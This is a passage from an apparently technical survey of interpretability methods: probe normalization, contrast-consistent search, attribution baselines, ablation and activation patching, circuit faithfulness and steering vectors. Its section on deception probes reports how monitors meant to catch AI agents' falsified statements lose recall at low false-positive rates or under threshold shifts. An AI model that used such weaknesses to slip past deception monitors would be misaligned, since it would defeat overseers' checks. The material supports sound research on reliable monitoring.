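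Standardizing can turn one probe into the other. After dividing by the within-class standard deviations, the mean difference is (0.2, 1), which corresponds to weights of (0.02, 1) on the raw activations. So two papers can both report a "difference-of-means probe" but use quite different directions. When dimensions are correlated, only whitening with the within-class covariance makes the two probes match.

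As with whitening, the researcher has to add a small constant to the variances when there are fewer examples than dimensions, and the result then depends on scale again.

The table shows which transforms change how a probe ranks texts, assuming that training reaches a unique optimum, the covariance has an inverse, and the researcher sets a new threshold after each transform.

| Probe | Subtract one mean | Divide everything by s | Standardize | Unit-norm |
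|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, free intercept, no penalty | Same | Same | Same | Can change |
| Logistic regression, free intercept, L2 penalty | Same | Penalty grows by s² | Can change | Can change |
| Logistic regression, no intercept, L2 penalty | Can change | Penalty grows by s² | Can change | Can change |
| Difference of means | Same | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Covariance-corrected | Same | Same | Same | Can change |

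### Rogue dimensions

A few dominant dimensions were already a known problem in earlier language models. Previous work had found that random words looked nearly identical in the later layers. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied this in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, each with 768 dimensions. They split the cosine similarity of random token pairs into one contribution per dimension. In one XLNet layer, the average similarity was 0.98, and a single dimension contributed 99.6% of it. They called such dimensions rogue. The largest values often occurred at the first position or at periods, much like the massive activations described above.

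Rogue dimensions also determined which pairs of activations looked similar. After one dimension was removed from a late BERT layer, the new similarities explained only 5% of the variance in the original ones. But in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, setting the dominant dimensions to zero barely changed the models' predictions.

Timkey and van Schijndel then compared the models' similarities with people's ratings of word pairs. On raw activations, agreement fell sharply in the late layers of some models. Standardizing improved agreement in nearly every layer, and the late layers did about as well as the middle ones, so their apparent loss of information about word meaning came largely from the choice of preprocessing. Subtracting the mean alone wasn't enough in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because the rogue dimensions still had very high variance. Better agreement with human ratings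 doesn't show that the model itself gives every dimension equal weight.

### Centering contrast pairs

For an unsupervised probe, centering can decide what the probe detects. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a direction that represents truth without using any labels. They gave the model each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe to assign probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ to the two versions by minimizing

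[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the second rules out answering 0.5 to both.

The two versions differ in their last word and in whether they are true. A probe that gives every "Yes" version a probability of 1 and every "No" version 0 minimizes the loss but has learned nothing about truth. Burns and colleagues therefore center the "Yes" and "No" versions separately, subtracting each group's own mean. Suppose the first coordinate is 5 for "Yes" and −5 for "No", and the second is 1 for true and −1 for false. Subtracting one overall mean would leave the first coordinate unchanged. Separate centering sets it to 0 everywhere, and the second coordinate keeps its values if each group has equal numbers of true and false statements. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own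 calibrated answers.

Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, "dividing by the average norm" of each group "times √d", where d is the number of dimensions. This wording could mean multiplying by √d after the division or including √d in the divisor, and the results differ by a factor of d. Later papers on the method describe dividing by the standard deviation instead. Burns and colleagues considered scaling less essential than centering.

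Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, objected that the CCS loss doesn't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether they mention an animal. For any such property, a probe has zero loss if it sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the property holds, and does the reverse when it doesn't. The property CCS finds must therefore depend on which one is most prominent in the activations. To test this, they added "Banana" to half of the movie-review prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy on sentiment fell to chance, and many CCS probes predicted the added word perfectly. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion.

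A random word that appears in both versions of a prompt may not cancel out when one version's activations are subtracted from the other's. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain that a model may also represent combinations, such as "positive" together with "Banana". Suppose that, along some direction, the two versions differ by 3 in banana prompts and by 1 in shed prompts. Centering over the whole dataset subtracts the average of 2, which leaves 1 for banana prompts and −1 for shed prompts, so the sign perfectly identifies the random word.

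Laurito and colleagues' remedy is to center and scale within clusters. To form the clusters, they average the two activations of each pair, which should remove information about truth, and group similar averages. If the clusters match the random words, centering each cluster removes the difference between the words. For Mistral-7B, this raised CCS accuracy from 0.53 to 0.77 with random words and from 0.56 to 0.77 with Alice's opinion. Logistic regression with labels reached 0.94 and 0.85, respectively. Clustering did not help when the prompt's wording changed how the model represented truth. Laurito and colleagues also found weaker distraction than Farquhar and colleagues had, and in one experiment they could not replicate the failure. The remedy adds new choices, including the clustering algorithm and the minimum cluster size, which Laurito and colleagues set to five.

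### What papers on deception probes report

Recent work on deception uses labels, so it avoids this ambiguity, but the settings still vary. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* standardizes activations "across the dataset" and uses an L2 constant of 1, chosen by a search. It compares probes by AUROC, which needs no threshold. The linear probes in *Telling FIBS* divide each layer's activations by their root-mean-square length over 512 training examples and don't center them. One of the paper's larger probes also subtracts the training mean, and another rescales each token's vector separately. Comparing these probes therefore partly compares their preprocessing, although the linear probes' free intercept makes up for the missing centering.

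To use a probe as an alarm, a researcher also has to choose a threshold. Researchers often do this by fixing the false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases the probe flags), and then report recall (the share of bad cases it catches). A high AUROC doesn't guarantee good recall at a low false-positive rate. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified statements by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the bad cases at a 2% false-positive rate and only 18.9% at 1%.

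Errors in setting the threshold can also change a headline result. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) replicated a well-known deception probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), who had reported recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. After they corrected it, recall was 73.2%. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it could not have revealed the problem.

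### Moving a threshold to new data

A threshold can fail on new data even when the probe still ranks texts correctly. Suppose honest texts have normally distributed scores, and a researcher sets the threshold to flag 5% of them. If all scores in a new dataset are one standard deviation higher, the same threshold flags 26% of honest texts. AUROC stays the same because the order of the texts hasn't changed. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) defines "calibration transfer" as a threshold's ability to keep its intended false-positive rate on other harmless data. It warns that curated prompts can differ substantially from what real users send to chatbots.

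*Telling FIBS* set probe thresholds to flag 5% of held-out honest examples from the training distribution, then tested them on politically sensitive questions. For Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the thresholds transferred well for two of the four probe types, which caught 86–100% of deceptive answers and flagged at most 4% of honest ones. For the 2-billion-parameter model, three types flagged most of the honest answers. The honest answers for each model came from only 2 to 22 questions, so the exact rates are uncertain. The paper's main recall figures for AI agents at a 1% false-positive rate don't measure transfer, because their thresholds were set on the evaluation data itself.

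Probes for harmful requests have often done worse. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested five probes with an AUROC of at least 0.996 on their original task. With unchanged thresholds, they flagged between 48 and 69 of 70 harmless requests matched to harmful ones. Choosing new thresholds on matched examples still left error rates of 23–33%, so the original thresholds caused only some of the errors.

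In *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), a threshold set on harmless prompts worked well on paraphrases. The same threshold caught 3% of harmful prompts in a dataset of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), while the best threshold would have caught 25%. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) held out one dataset at a time and found that the best threshold for its malicious-prompt classifier ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes with over 98% accuracy lost 15 to 99 percentage points on new datasets. Accuracy depends on both ranking and threshold, so those drops don't show whether the ranking or the threshold failed.

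### Leakage from the test set

Centering each new dataset on its own mean can correct a shift in scores, but it uses information from the test set (leakage). Each text's score then depends on the other texts in the set, and a monitor that checks messages as they arrive has no set to average over.

The correction also depends on the mix of classes. Suppose honest texts score 0 and deceptive texts score 2. In a balanced test set the mean is 1, so subtracting it moves honest texts to −1 and deceptive texts to 1, and a threshold of 0 separates them by a wide margin. If only 1% of texts are deceptive, the mean is 0.02, so honest texts move to −0.02 and a little noise will push many of them over the threshold.

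Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets and normalized each one separately when they tested transfer. They also tried reading the probe's output as "yes" and as "no" and reported the higher accuracy, a choice that uses the test labels. Laurito and colleagues also normalized the test set with its own statistics, partly to keep their results comparable. Using the test set's own statistics is reasonable for a method that answers a whole batch of questions at once, but the accuracy may not carry over to single questions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* describes its normalization as "across the dataset", which leaves open whether test texts get the training mean and scale or their own.

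To avoid leakage, researchers usually compute the mean and scale on the training data and keep them fixed. *Shared Doubt* (2026), which trains probes to predict whether a model's answer is correct, applies the training values unchanged to test sets in the same language and in others. In cross-validation, researchers need to recompute them for each training fold, as *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* does. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* saves the mean and scale in a file next to each probe and reuses them on other datasets. Without these values, nobody can apply the probe's weights correctly to raw activations. A simple test for leakage is to score one text alone and then as part of the full test set. If the score changes by more than rounding error, some step is using the other texts.

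## Choosing a baseline for attribution and ablation

A probe's intercept can often offset the effect of centering, but attribution and ablation have no equivalent correction. Changing the baseline or replacement value can change the result even when the model and input stay the same.

### Integrated gradients

Scores based on a single gradient can miss a feature whose effect has leveled off. Suppose f(x) equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although raising x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to solve this problem. The method averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x, then multiplies by the distance:

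IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so x gets a score of 0.5 × 2 = 1.

The scores always add up to the difference between the two outputs, a property called completeness:

Σ IGᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

Changing the baseline can reverse which feature looks more important. Take f = 2a + b at the input (1, 3), where the output is 5. With a baseline of (0, 0), a scores 2 and b scores 3. With a baseline of (0, 3), a still scores 2 but b scores 0, because b has the same value in the baseline and the input. Both sets of scores satisfy completeness, since the first adds up to 5 − 0 and the second to 5 − 3.

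Any feature that doesn't differ from the baseline gets a score of zero, however much the model depends on it. *Beyond Attention* (2026) uses this deliberately to study a transformer for gut bacteria, in which each token is the sum of a species embedding and an abundance embedding. Its baseline keeps the species and sets only the abundance to its learned zero level, so the scores measure only the effect of abundance. The species embeddings get a score of zero even if the model relies on them.

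Researchers replace the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct difference, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the total and adding points if the error is too large. This check can detect a poor approximation but not a poor baseline, because completeness holds for every baseline.

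### Adding a constant to every input

Suppose someone stores a and b with 10 added to each, and changes the function to f = 2a + b − 30 to compensate. The input is now (11, 13) and the output is still 5. With a baseline of (0, 0), a now scores 22 and b scores 13, so the ranking has flipped even though the function's outputs haven't changed. If the baseline moves to (10, 10) along with the data, the scores are 2 and 3 again.

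In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) compared two versions of a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. One took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. They changed the biases to cancel the shift, so both versions had the same weights, predictions and gradients. However, multiplying the gradient by the input gave different scores for the two versions, and so did integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients with a black image as the baseline gave the same scores, because they defined black as the lowest pixel value in the data, which moved with the shift. When they shifted the inputs by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, the black baseline also gave different scores.

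Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, objected that the comparison was unfair to the zero baseline, which stayed fixed while the black one moved. When Tan shifted both, the zero baseline also gave consistent scores, but Tan reports that this didn't work for a cross-shaped shift. This exception is surprising because the scores are mathematically identical for any shift applied to both the input and the baseline, as long as the network fully compensates for it. Perhaps the adjusted network didn't compensate exactly.

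The meaning of a "zero baseline" is unclear unless a paper reports the scale of its inputs. Image models often take standardized pixels, for which zero is the average color rather than black. Similarly, if a researcher has subtracted the mean from a component's activations, setting them to zero is the same as setting the original activations to their mean.

### What each baseline treats as absent

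Researchers usually want the baseline to represent missing information, but there are several ways to define "missing".

| Baseline | What it treats as absent | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Any value other than 0 | Features whose real value is near 0, such as dark pixels in a black-and-white scan |
| Mean of the data | Whatever makes this input unusual | Features with typical values |
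| Blurred input | Fine detail | Large smooth areas, which blurring barely changes |
| Random noise | Recognizable structure | Features that happen to match the noise, which differ from draw to draw |
| Samples from the data | Differences from other real inputs, on average | Features that most inputs share |
| Maximum entropy | Evidence for any one output | Features that the input shares with whichever neutral point the search finds |
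| Counterfactual | Evidence for one property, such as a disease | Everything the two inputs have in common |
| Padding token | The word, but not its place in the text | Effects of the word that padding happens to reproduce |
| Mask token | The word, in models that learned to fill in masks | Whatever the model can infer from the mask's position |

In a method called expected gradients, researchers compute scores against many baselines sampled from the data and average them. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the averaged scores add up to f(x) minus the mean output over the baselines. In the example above, using (0, 0) and (0, 3) equally often gives average scores of 2 and 1.5, which add up to 5 − 1.5. Averaging makes the result depend less on one arbitrary choice, but it hides the fact that b's score was 3 with one baseline and 0 with the other.

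Tan instead searches for an input that makes the model's output probabilities as even as possible, since such an input doesn't favor any class. On toy datasets where Tan knew which features mattered, the best single-value baseline was close to the one with the highest entropy. In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) also aim for an even output, but rather than fixing a baseline input in advance, they change the real input step by step until the model's prediction is nearly uniform. Across six image classifiers, this clearly improved one evaluation metric and was only competitive on the others. An even output is a less natural reference for a language model. For GPT-2, it would mean giving about 50,000 tokens the same probability, whereas a model with no context would give common words a higher probability than rare ones.

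Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, recommend a baseline on the decision boundary, where the classes are tied. A positive score then means that a feature pushes the input toward the predicted class, and a negative score means that it pushes the input away. They validated the method on synthetic data only. For a task with two candidate answers, such as "Mary" and "John", the equivalent would be a baseline at which the logit difference is zero.

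The most direct comparison comes from medical imaging. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) applied integrated gradients to classifiers for three kinds of images and measured how much of the total attribution score fell outside the region annotators had marked as diseased. They propose a counterfactual baseline, which is a healthy version of the same image produced by a generative model.

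| Baseline | Pressure in the esophagus | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Ones | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Blurred | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Uniform noise | 92% | 94% | 82% |
| 50 training images | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| Healthy version, diffusion model | 75% | 85% | 60% |
| Healthy version, autoencoder | 72% | 88% | 61% |

No standard baseline was best on all three datasets. A baseline of zeros did well on brain scans but poorly on the esophagus recordings, where one sign of disease is a lack of pressure, recorded as low values. Zeros nearly match those values, so the diseased region gets almost no attribution score. Using the healthy versions as baselines was best or close to best on all three datasets.

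These percentages measure agreement with the annotators, not with the model. If a classifier relied on a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, an accurate attribution would score low. Geiger and colleagues found possible evidence of this problem. They kept only the scores inside the marked regions and then removed pixels in order of score. If the classifier relied on those regions, its confidence should have dropped quickly, but it didn't on any of the datasets. They could not tell whether the classifiers were using other parts of the image or the altered images were too unlike real ones.

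### Baselines for text

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended an all-zero embedding as the baseline for text. They acknowledged that no real text produces one, but argued that training gives unimportant words short embedding vectors, so a zero vector represents the limit of unimportance. Neither of their text models, a question classifier and a translation system, was a transformer. Llama and similar models normalize the embedding before the first attention module, so shrinking it to a tenth of its length hardly changes what that module receives. The module's input then changes abruptly close to zero, and a sum of gradients at only a few points can miss that change.

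A stronger objection is that the model never learned to treat zeros as missing text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about both zero embeddings and padding tokens in autoregressive models, which predict one token after another. Training software normally hides padding from the model, so its response to visible padding is more or less accidental. The paper's own model, Steerling-8B, learned to fill in masked tokens and saw the mask token at every position, so the mask is a reasonable baseline for it. However, its training included only mask and word embeddings, not the blends on the line between them. GPT-2 and Llama have no mask token, so they can't use this baseline.

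Researchers also have to decide which tokens the baseline leaves unchanged. For RoBERTa, which was trained with masks, *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four baselines: zeros, mask tokens, padding and the mean embedding. All four leave the special tokens unchanged, so those tokens score zero. This keeps attention sinks and massive activations out of the ranking, but researchers then can't tell from the scores whether a special token mattered.

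Papers differ widely in how much of this they report. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), a study of models that process text and images, reports nearly all of it. Its baseline keeps the chat template, special tokens and attention mask, replaces the user's text with padding tokens (or end-of-text tokens if the model has no padding token), and replaces the image with a black one. The paper also reports using only 8 points for the integral, so readers can see that this is well below the usual 20 to 300.

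*Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) used the default baseline in Captum, an attribution library, so readers have to look up what it was. For another attribution method, the paper replaced every token ID with 0. That ID stands for an exclamation mark in GPT-2's vocabulary and an unknown word in Llama 2's, so the same line of code gives different baselines for different models.

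Real text can also serve as the baseline. *XU-RS* (2026), which traces a model's uncertainty about multiple-choice answers to words in the question, compares each prompt with prompts from the training data. For one model it used 256 reference prompts and 512 samples, and it excluded special tokens, punctuation and formatting labels from the ranking. To test the scores, it set the embedding of the top-ranked token to zero and compared the effect with that of zeroing 20 randomly chosen tokens. The ranking and the test therefore represent a missing token differently, so a token could score high on one and low on the other.

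*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) keeps crude replacements, such as black patches for images and a placeholder string for words, and calibrates the classifier to correct the bias they cause. After calibration, two popular attribution methods gave more accurate scores by the paper's measure. But these scores describe the calibrated classifier, which may respond differently from the original.

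The recent papers recommend different baselines, but none treats zeros as a safe default. For a language model without a mask token, real text is probably the best choice, either many reference prompts or one prompt that differs in the property of interest. However, if the single baseline prompt for the Mary-and-John sentence changes only the second "John" to "Mary", that word gets the entire score and every other word gets zero. Such a pair is therefore less useful for scoring words than for studying the model's internal components, whose activations can differ at every later token.

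### Four ways to replace an activation

Ablation involves the same choice. Suppose an attention head adds 5.2 to the logit difference on one prompt and 5 on average over similar prompts, and ablating it doesn't change what later components contribute. Replacing the head's output with zero lowers the logit difference by 5.2, while replacing it with the mean output lowers the difference by only 0.2. Two researchers who chose different baselines would therefore disagree about whether the head is essential or nearly irrelevant.

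Zero ablation removes an attention head's entire output, including the constant part that later layers may rely on like a bias. The result can also depend on the software, because a library that folds value biases has already moved some of that constant part out of the head.

**Mean ablation** removes only what is specific to the prompt. But the mean can be a value the head never produces. If the head outputs 2 on half of all prompts and 8 on the other half, its mean of 5 may be as unusual an input to later layers as zero.

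**Resampling** avoids this by using the head's output on another real prompt. If that output is 4.7, the logit difference falls by 0.5, and if it is 5.6, the logit difference rises by 0.4. Because the effect depends on which prompt is used, researchers need to average over many prompts. When later layers respond linearly, the average effect is the same as with mean ablation.

Researchers usually apply noise at the start of the model by adding random numbers to the embeddings of a few important words, which disturbs everything computed from them. They then restore one component at a time to see which one brings back the answer.

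In both mean and resampling ablation, the choice of reference prompts determines what the ablation removes. If every reference prompt calls for a name as the next word, replacing activations removes information about which name should follow but preserves the information that a name should follow. Researchers who ablate a single SAE feature face the same choice.

### Noise compared with a different word

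In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested how much the method of corrupting a prompt changes the results. They ran the model on a clean prompt and a corrupted one, then ran the corrupted prompt again with one component's activation restored from the clean run. To corrupt the prompt, they either added noise with three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings or replaced a phrase with a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

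The first test concerned a well-known claim that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early and middle MLPs. On 145 pairs of factual prompts, corrupting the prompt with noise produced a clear peak in the effect of restoring MLPs around layer 16 of 48. When a different word was substituted instead, the peak was hardly noticeable. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many neighboring layers were restored together. Restoring several layers together also exaggerated the peak, which was typically at least 20% higher than the sum of the layers' separate effects.

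The second test was the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, for which earlier researchers had described a circuit of attention heads. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" in 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. They got the following results when they measured effects by the probability of the right name.

| Heads in the published circuit | Detected with a different word | Detected with noise |
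|---|---|---|
| Copy the right name to the output | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Notice that a name occurs twice | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Steer attention away from the repeated name | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Lower the score of the right name | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Induction heads, which also respond to repetition | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Each method found 6 of these 13 heads, but not the same 6. In almost every variant, corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" instead of the second "John" revealed all three heads that copy the right name. So a head that seems unimportant may just not depend on the word the researcher changed.

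Noise also seems to disrupt the model in ways largely unrelated to the missing information. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the name gave "Mary" an average of 58% of their attention. When "Mary" replaced the second "John", they correctly attended to "John" instead. With noise, they split their attention, giving 26% to "Mary" and 21% to "John". Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, which recovered the full logit difference when the name had been replaced but only 49% of it when noise had been added. Noise also made one early head appear harmful, although earlier work had found that this head helps.

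These results favor swapping words over using noise, and Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping whenever a suitable word exists. They don't claim that findings obtained with noise are false. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping words gave a sharper peak than noise did.

Changing the metric also reversed which tokens had the larger effect. In GPT-2 XL, they compared the effects of restoring MLPs at the subject's last token with those at its middle tokens. With noise, the last token's total effect was 1.74 times that of the middle tokens when they measured probability, but 0.77 times when they measured logit difference.

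Probability can also miss heads that lower the score of the right answer. After the word swap, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could reduce it by at most 0.03. The detection cutoff was a drop of 0.027, so one known harmful head, which caused a drop of 0.022, went undetected. Logit difference has no lower limit, and using it revealed that head. It also cancels out the effect of heads that raise the scores of all names equally. Zhang and Nanda prefer logit difference for these reasons.

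### How faithful is a circuit?

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the tests that seven earlier studies had used to confirm circuits and found that no two used the same ablation procedure. They then varied the procedure for the Mary-and-John circuit. In the original test, which replaced everything outside the circuit with mean activations, the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference.

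Ablating connections between components gave much higher scores than ablating whole components. With the circuit's own token positions, the median score was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. This was a problem because this version best matched the published description of the circuit. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position also lowered scores. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit preferred the wrong name.

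Even the order of averaging changed the score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, so the score is 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. On real prompts, Miller and colleagues found that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, some of which had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores this large can occur when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

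The choice of replacement can also change which parts belong to a circuit. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so the correct algorithm was known. One connection in it carries only the position of each token. Replacing that signal with one from another prompt (resampling) changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every prompt, so the connection isn't counted as part of the circuit. Replacing it with zeros (zero ablation) removes the position information, which makes the connection essential. An earlier comparison of circuit-finding algorithms had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation, while the algorithms used resampling, so they seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both and tested connections throughout, all three algorithms found the circuit perfectly.

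Both studies used fairly small models, the largest with 6 billion parameters. Delisle and Tan's later results for Llama-3.1-8B are consistent with this pattern: using the mean for each position avoided the damage that the overall mean caused. "Mean ablation" is thus an incomplete description unless it specifies which mean was used. Other researchers have since tested combinations of the replacement value and six other choices to see how often the conclusion changes.

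### When disagreement is not an error

Miller and colleagues argue that the replacement is part of the question a researcher is asking, rather than concluding that one replacement is correct. A researcher who wants the circuit to include the components that make the model predict a name should use zeros. One who wants to know only how the model selects between the names should use the mean over prompts that all call for a name. On this view, the two results for the head in the earlier example don't conflict, because the head contributes 5.2 compared with an output of zero and 0.2 compared with its usual output.

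This is a good defense of studies that disagree, but only if their claims include the comparison. "This head is essential" leaves it out. A more useful claim is "Replacing this head's output with its mean at the same position, over 100 prompts with three different names, lowers the logit difference by 0.2," because another team can check it and see whether its own result contradicts it. For an ablation, a reader needs to know the replacement, the prompts it was computed from, the positions and connections it affects, whether it damages a clean run or repairs a corrupted one, and how the metric was computed and averaged. For integrated gradients, a reader needs to know the baseline's values after any normalization, the tokens it leaves unchanged, the model's output on it, and the number of points used on the line between the baseline and the input.

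The defense that different baselines answer different questions also has limits. Researchers who try several baselines and keep the one that gives the clearest picture have chosen their question to fit the answer. Some results are also hard to explain this way, such as the helpful head that looked harmful under noise, because few researchers want to know how a model behaves on embeddings that no text can produce.

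Some results suggest an error rather than a difference in the question being asked. If attribution scores don't add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, the sum used to compute them probably has too few points. If a region scores almost exactly zero, it may match the baseline. A circuit that scores far above 100% may be missing components that suppress the behavior. If the replacement activations are much longer or shorter than any the model produces on real text, part of the measured effect may come from later layers failing on unfamiliar input. Comparing their lengths with those from a few hundred ordinary prompts takes little time and catches the most extreme cases.

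## Building and scaling a steering vector

Steering adds a vector to an activation rather than replacing it, as ablation does. To build the vector, a researcher chooses examples, a layer, which tokens' activations to read, and how to turn those activations into one direction. To use it, the researcher also chooses how strongly to add it and at which tokens.

### From examples to a direction

The most common recipe, contrastive activation addition (CAA), starts from questions with two possible answers. For honesty, one question might be "Is Paris in France?", with "Yes" as the honest answer. The researcher runs the model on the question followed by each answer, reads the residual stream at the answer token, and averages the differences over N questions:

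v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

The subtraction removes whatever the two texts share, such as the topic. But if the honest answer were always "Yes", the vector would mostly separate "Yes" from "No", so researchers vary which answer is honest.

Other recipes build the vector from different text or tokens, which can matter a lot. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) steered three models toward behaviors such as mentioning coffee, using many emoji or refusing. They varied only the text and tokens used to build the vector. For each choice, they ran the same search over layers and strengths and kept the best result. They counted a response as a success if it showed the behavior and was still readable.

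| Text the model reads | Tokens used | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | Last | 34% | 51% | 59% | 48% |
| Instruction and question | Mean | 16% | 40% | 44% | 33% |
| The same plus an answer showing the behavior | Last | 6% | 21% | 47% | 25% |
| The same plus an answer showing the behavior | Mean | 23% | 53% | 52% | 43% |
| The answer alone | Last | 8% | 24% | 33% | 22% |
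| The answer alone | Mean | 12% | 19% | 28% | 20% |

Averaging activations over the example answers worked worst, even though those answers show the behavior. Ye and colleagues conclude that the most useful activations come just before the model produces the behavior. The best method still depended on the model. For Qwen, averaging over the prompt and answer worked slightly better than using the last prompt token.

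### Subtracting the average of ordinary text

Some targets have no natural opposite. A researcher who wants a model to write fantasy could average its activations on fantasy stories and use the result as the vector, but this average would point mostly in a direction that all text shares. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, explain this by splitting each activation into three parts:

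hᵢ = cᵢf + b + nᵢ

Each activation on the target text can be written as f + b + nᵢ, where f is the direction for the target, b is an offset common to all of the model's activations, and nᵢ is everything else. Averaging over many tokens shrinks the nᵢ part toward zero but leaves f and b. Suppose b is (100, 0, 0), fantasy adds (0, 3, 0) and sports adds (0, 0, 3). The averages for fantasy and sports are then (100, 3, 0) and (100, 0, 3), which are nearly identical, and adding either one shifts the model's activations almost entirely along b. Mean-centering subtracts the average activation on general text, which is approximately b, and leaves (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3).

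Real vectors behave much like this example. Jorgensen and colleagues listed the five tokens that best matched each vector in a late layer of GPT-2 XL. Without centering, the lists for fantasy, science fiction and sports were identical: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". With centering, the fantasy list included "enchanted" and "magical", and the sports list included "victorious".

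They also used vectors to make GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, carry out six simple tasks. At layer 15, accuracy was 45.7% with centering and 29.2% without. Most of the gain came from two tasks, naming a country's capital and translating from English to French. Centering did not help at every layer. Differences in the offset between layers didn't seem to predict where centering would help, so the offset probably doesn't fully explain why it does.

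Centering has no effect on CAA, just as it doesn't change the direction of a difference-of-means probe. But when a vector is built from one set of texts, its direction depends on which mean is subtracted. If a researcher subtracts the average activation on web pages from the average activation on fantasy stories, the vector will contain whatever distinguishes stories from web pages, as well as what is specific to fantasy. Subtracting the average activation on all kinds of stories would remove the part common to stories.

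### What a strength of 8 means

In the steering update h̃ = h + αv, the size of the change depends on the length of v as well as on α. Suppose two papers both report α = 8, but one uses a vector of length 3 and the other a vector of length 12. The changes then have lengths 24 and 96. If the residual stream has length 100 at that layer, they are 24% and 96% of its length. A reader who knows only α can't tell that the second change is four times as large as the first.

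Many researchers avoid this by scaling v to length 1, so that α is the length of the push. This discards information about how well the examples agree. The differences (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have length 5, but their average, (3, 0), has length 3. Two identical differences would have kept the length at 5. Losing this information may not matter much, since *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship across 50 behaviors between the size of the activation difference and the quality of steering. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) instead rescales the vectors for seven behaviors to their average length at each layer, so α = 1 means a push of average size for that layer.

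The length of the added vector does not determine its effect on its own, because the residual stream usually grows with depth. In GPT-2 XL, the stream gets about 4.5% longer per layer, so a stream of length 100 would reach about 240 after twenty more layers. An added vector of length 24 would be 24% of the stream's length at the earlier layer and 10% at the later one. Because each module takes a normalized stream as input, the same vector has less influence when added at the later layer. The equations in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) show that a vector added early persists to the output. However, its share of the stream shrinks as later modules add to the stream.

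Researchers therefore increasingly report strength relative to the stream's length. There are two versions of this. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the push separately at every token:

h̃ = h + α‖h‖v̂

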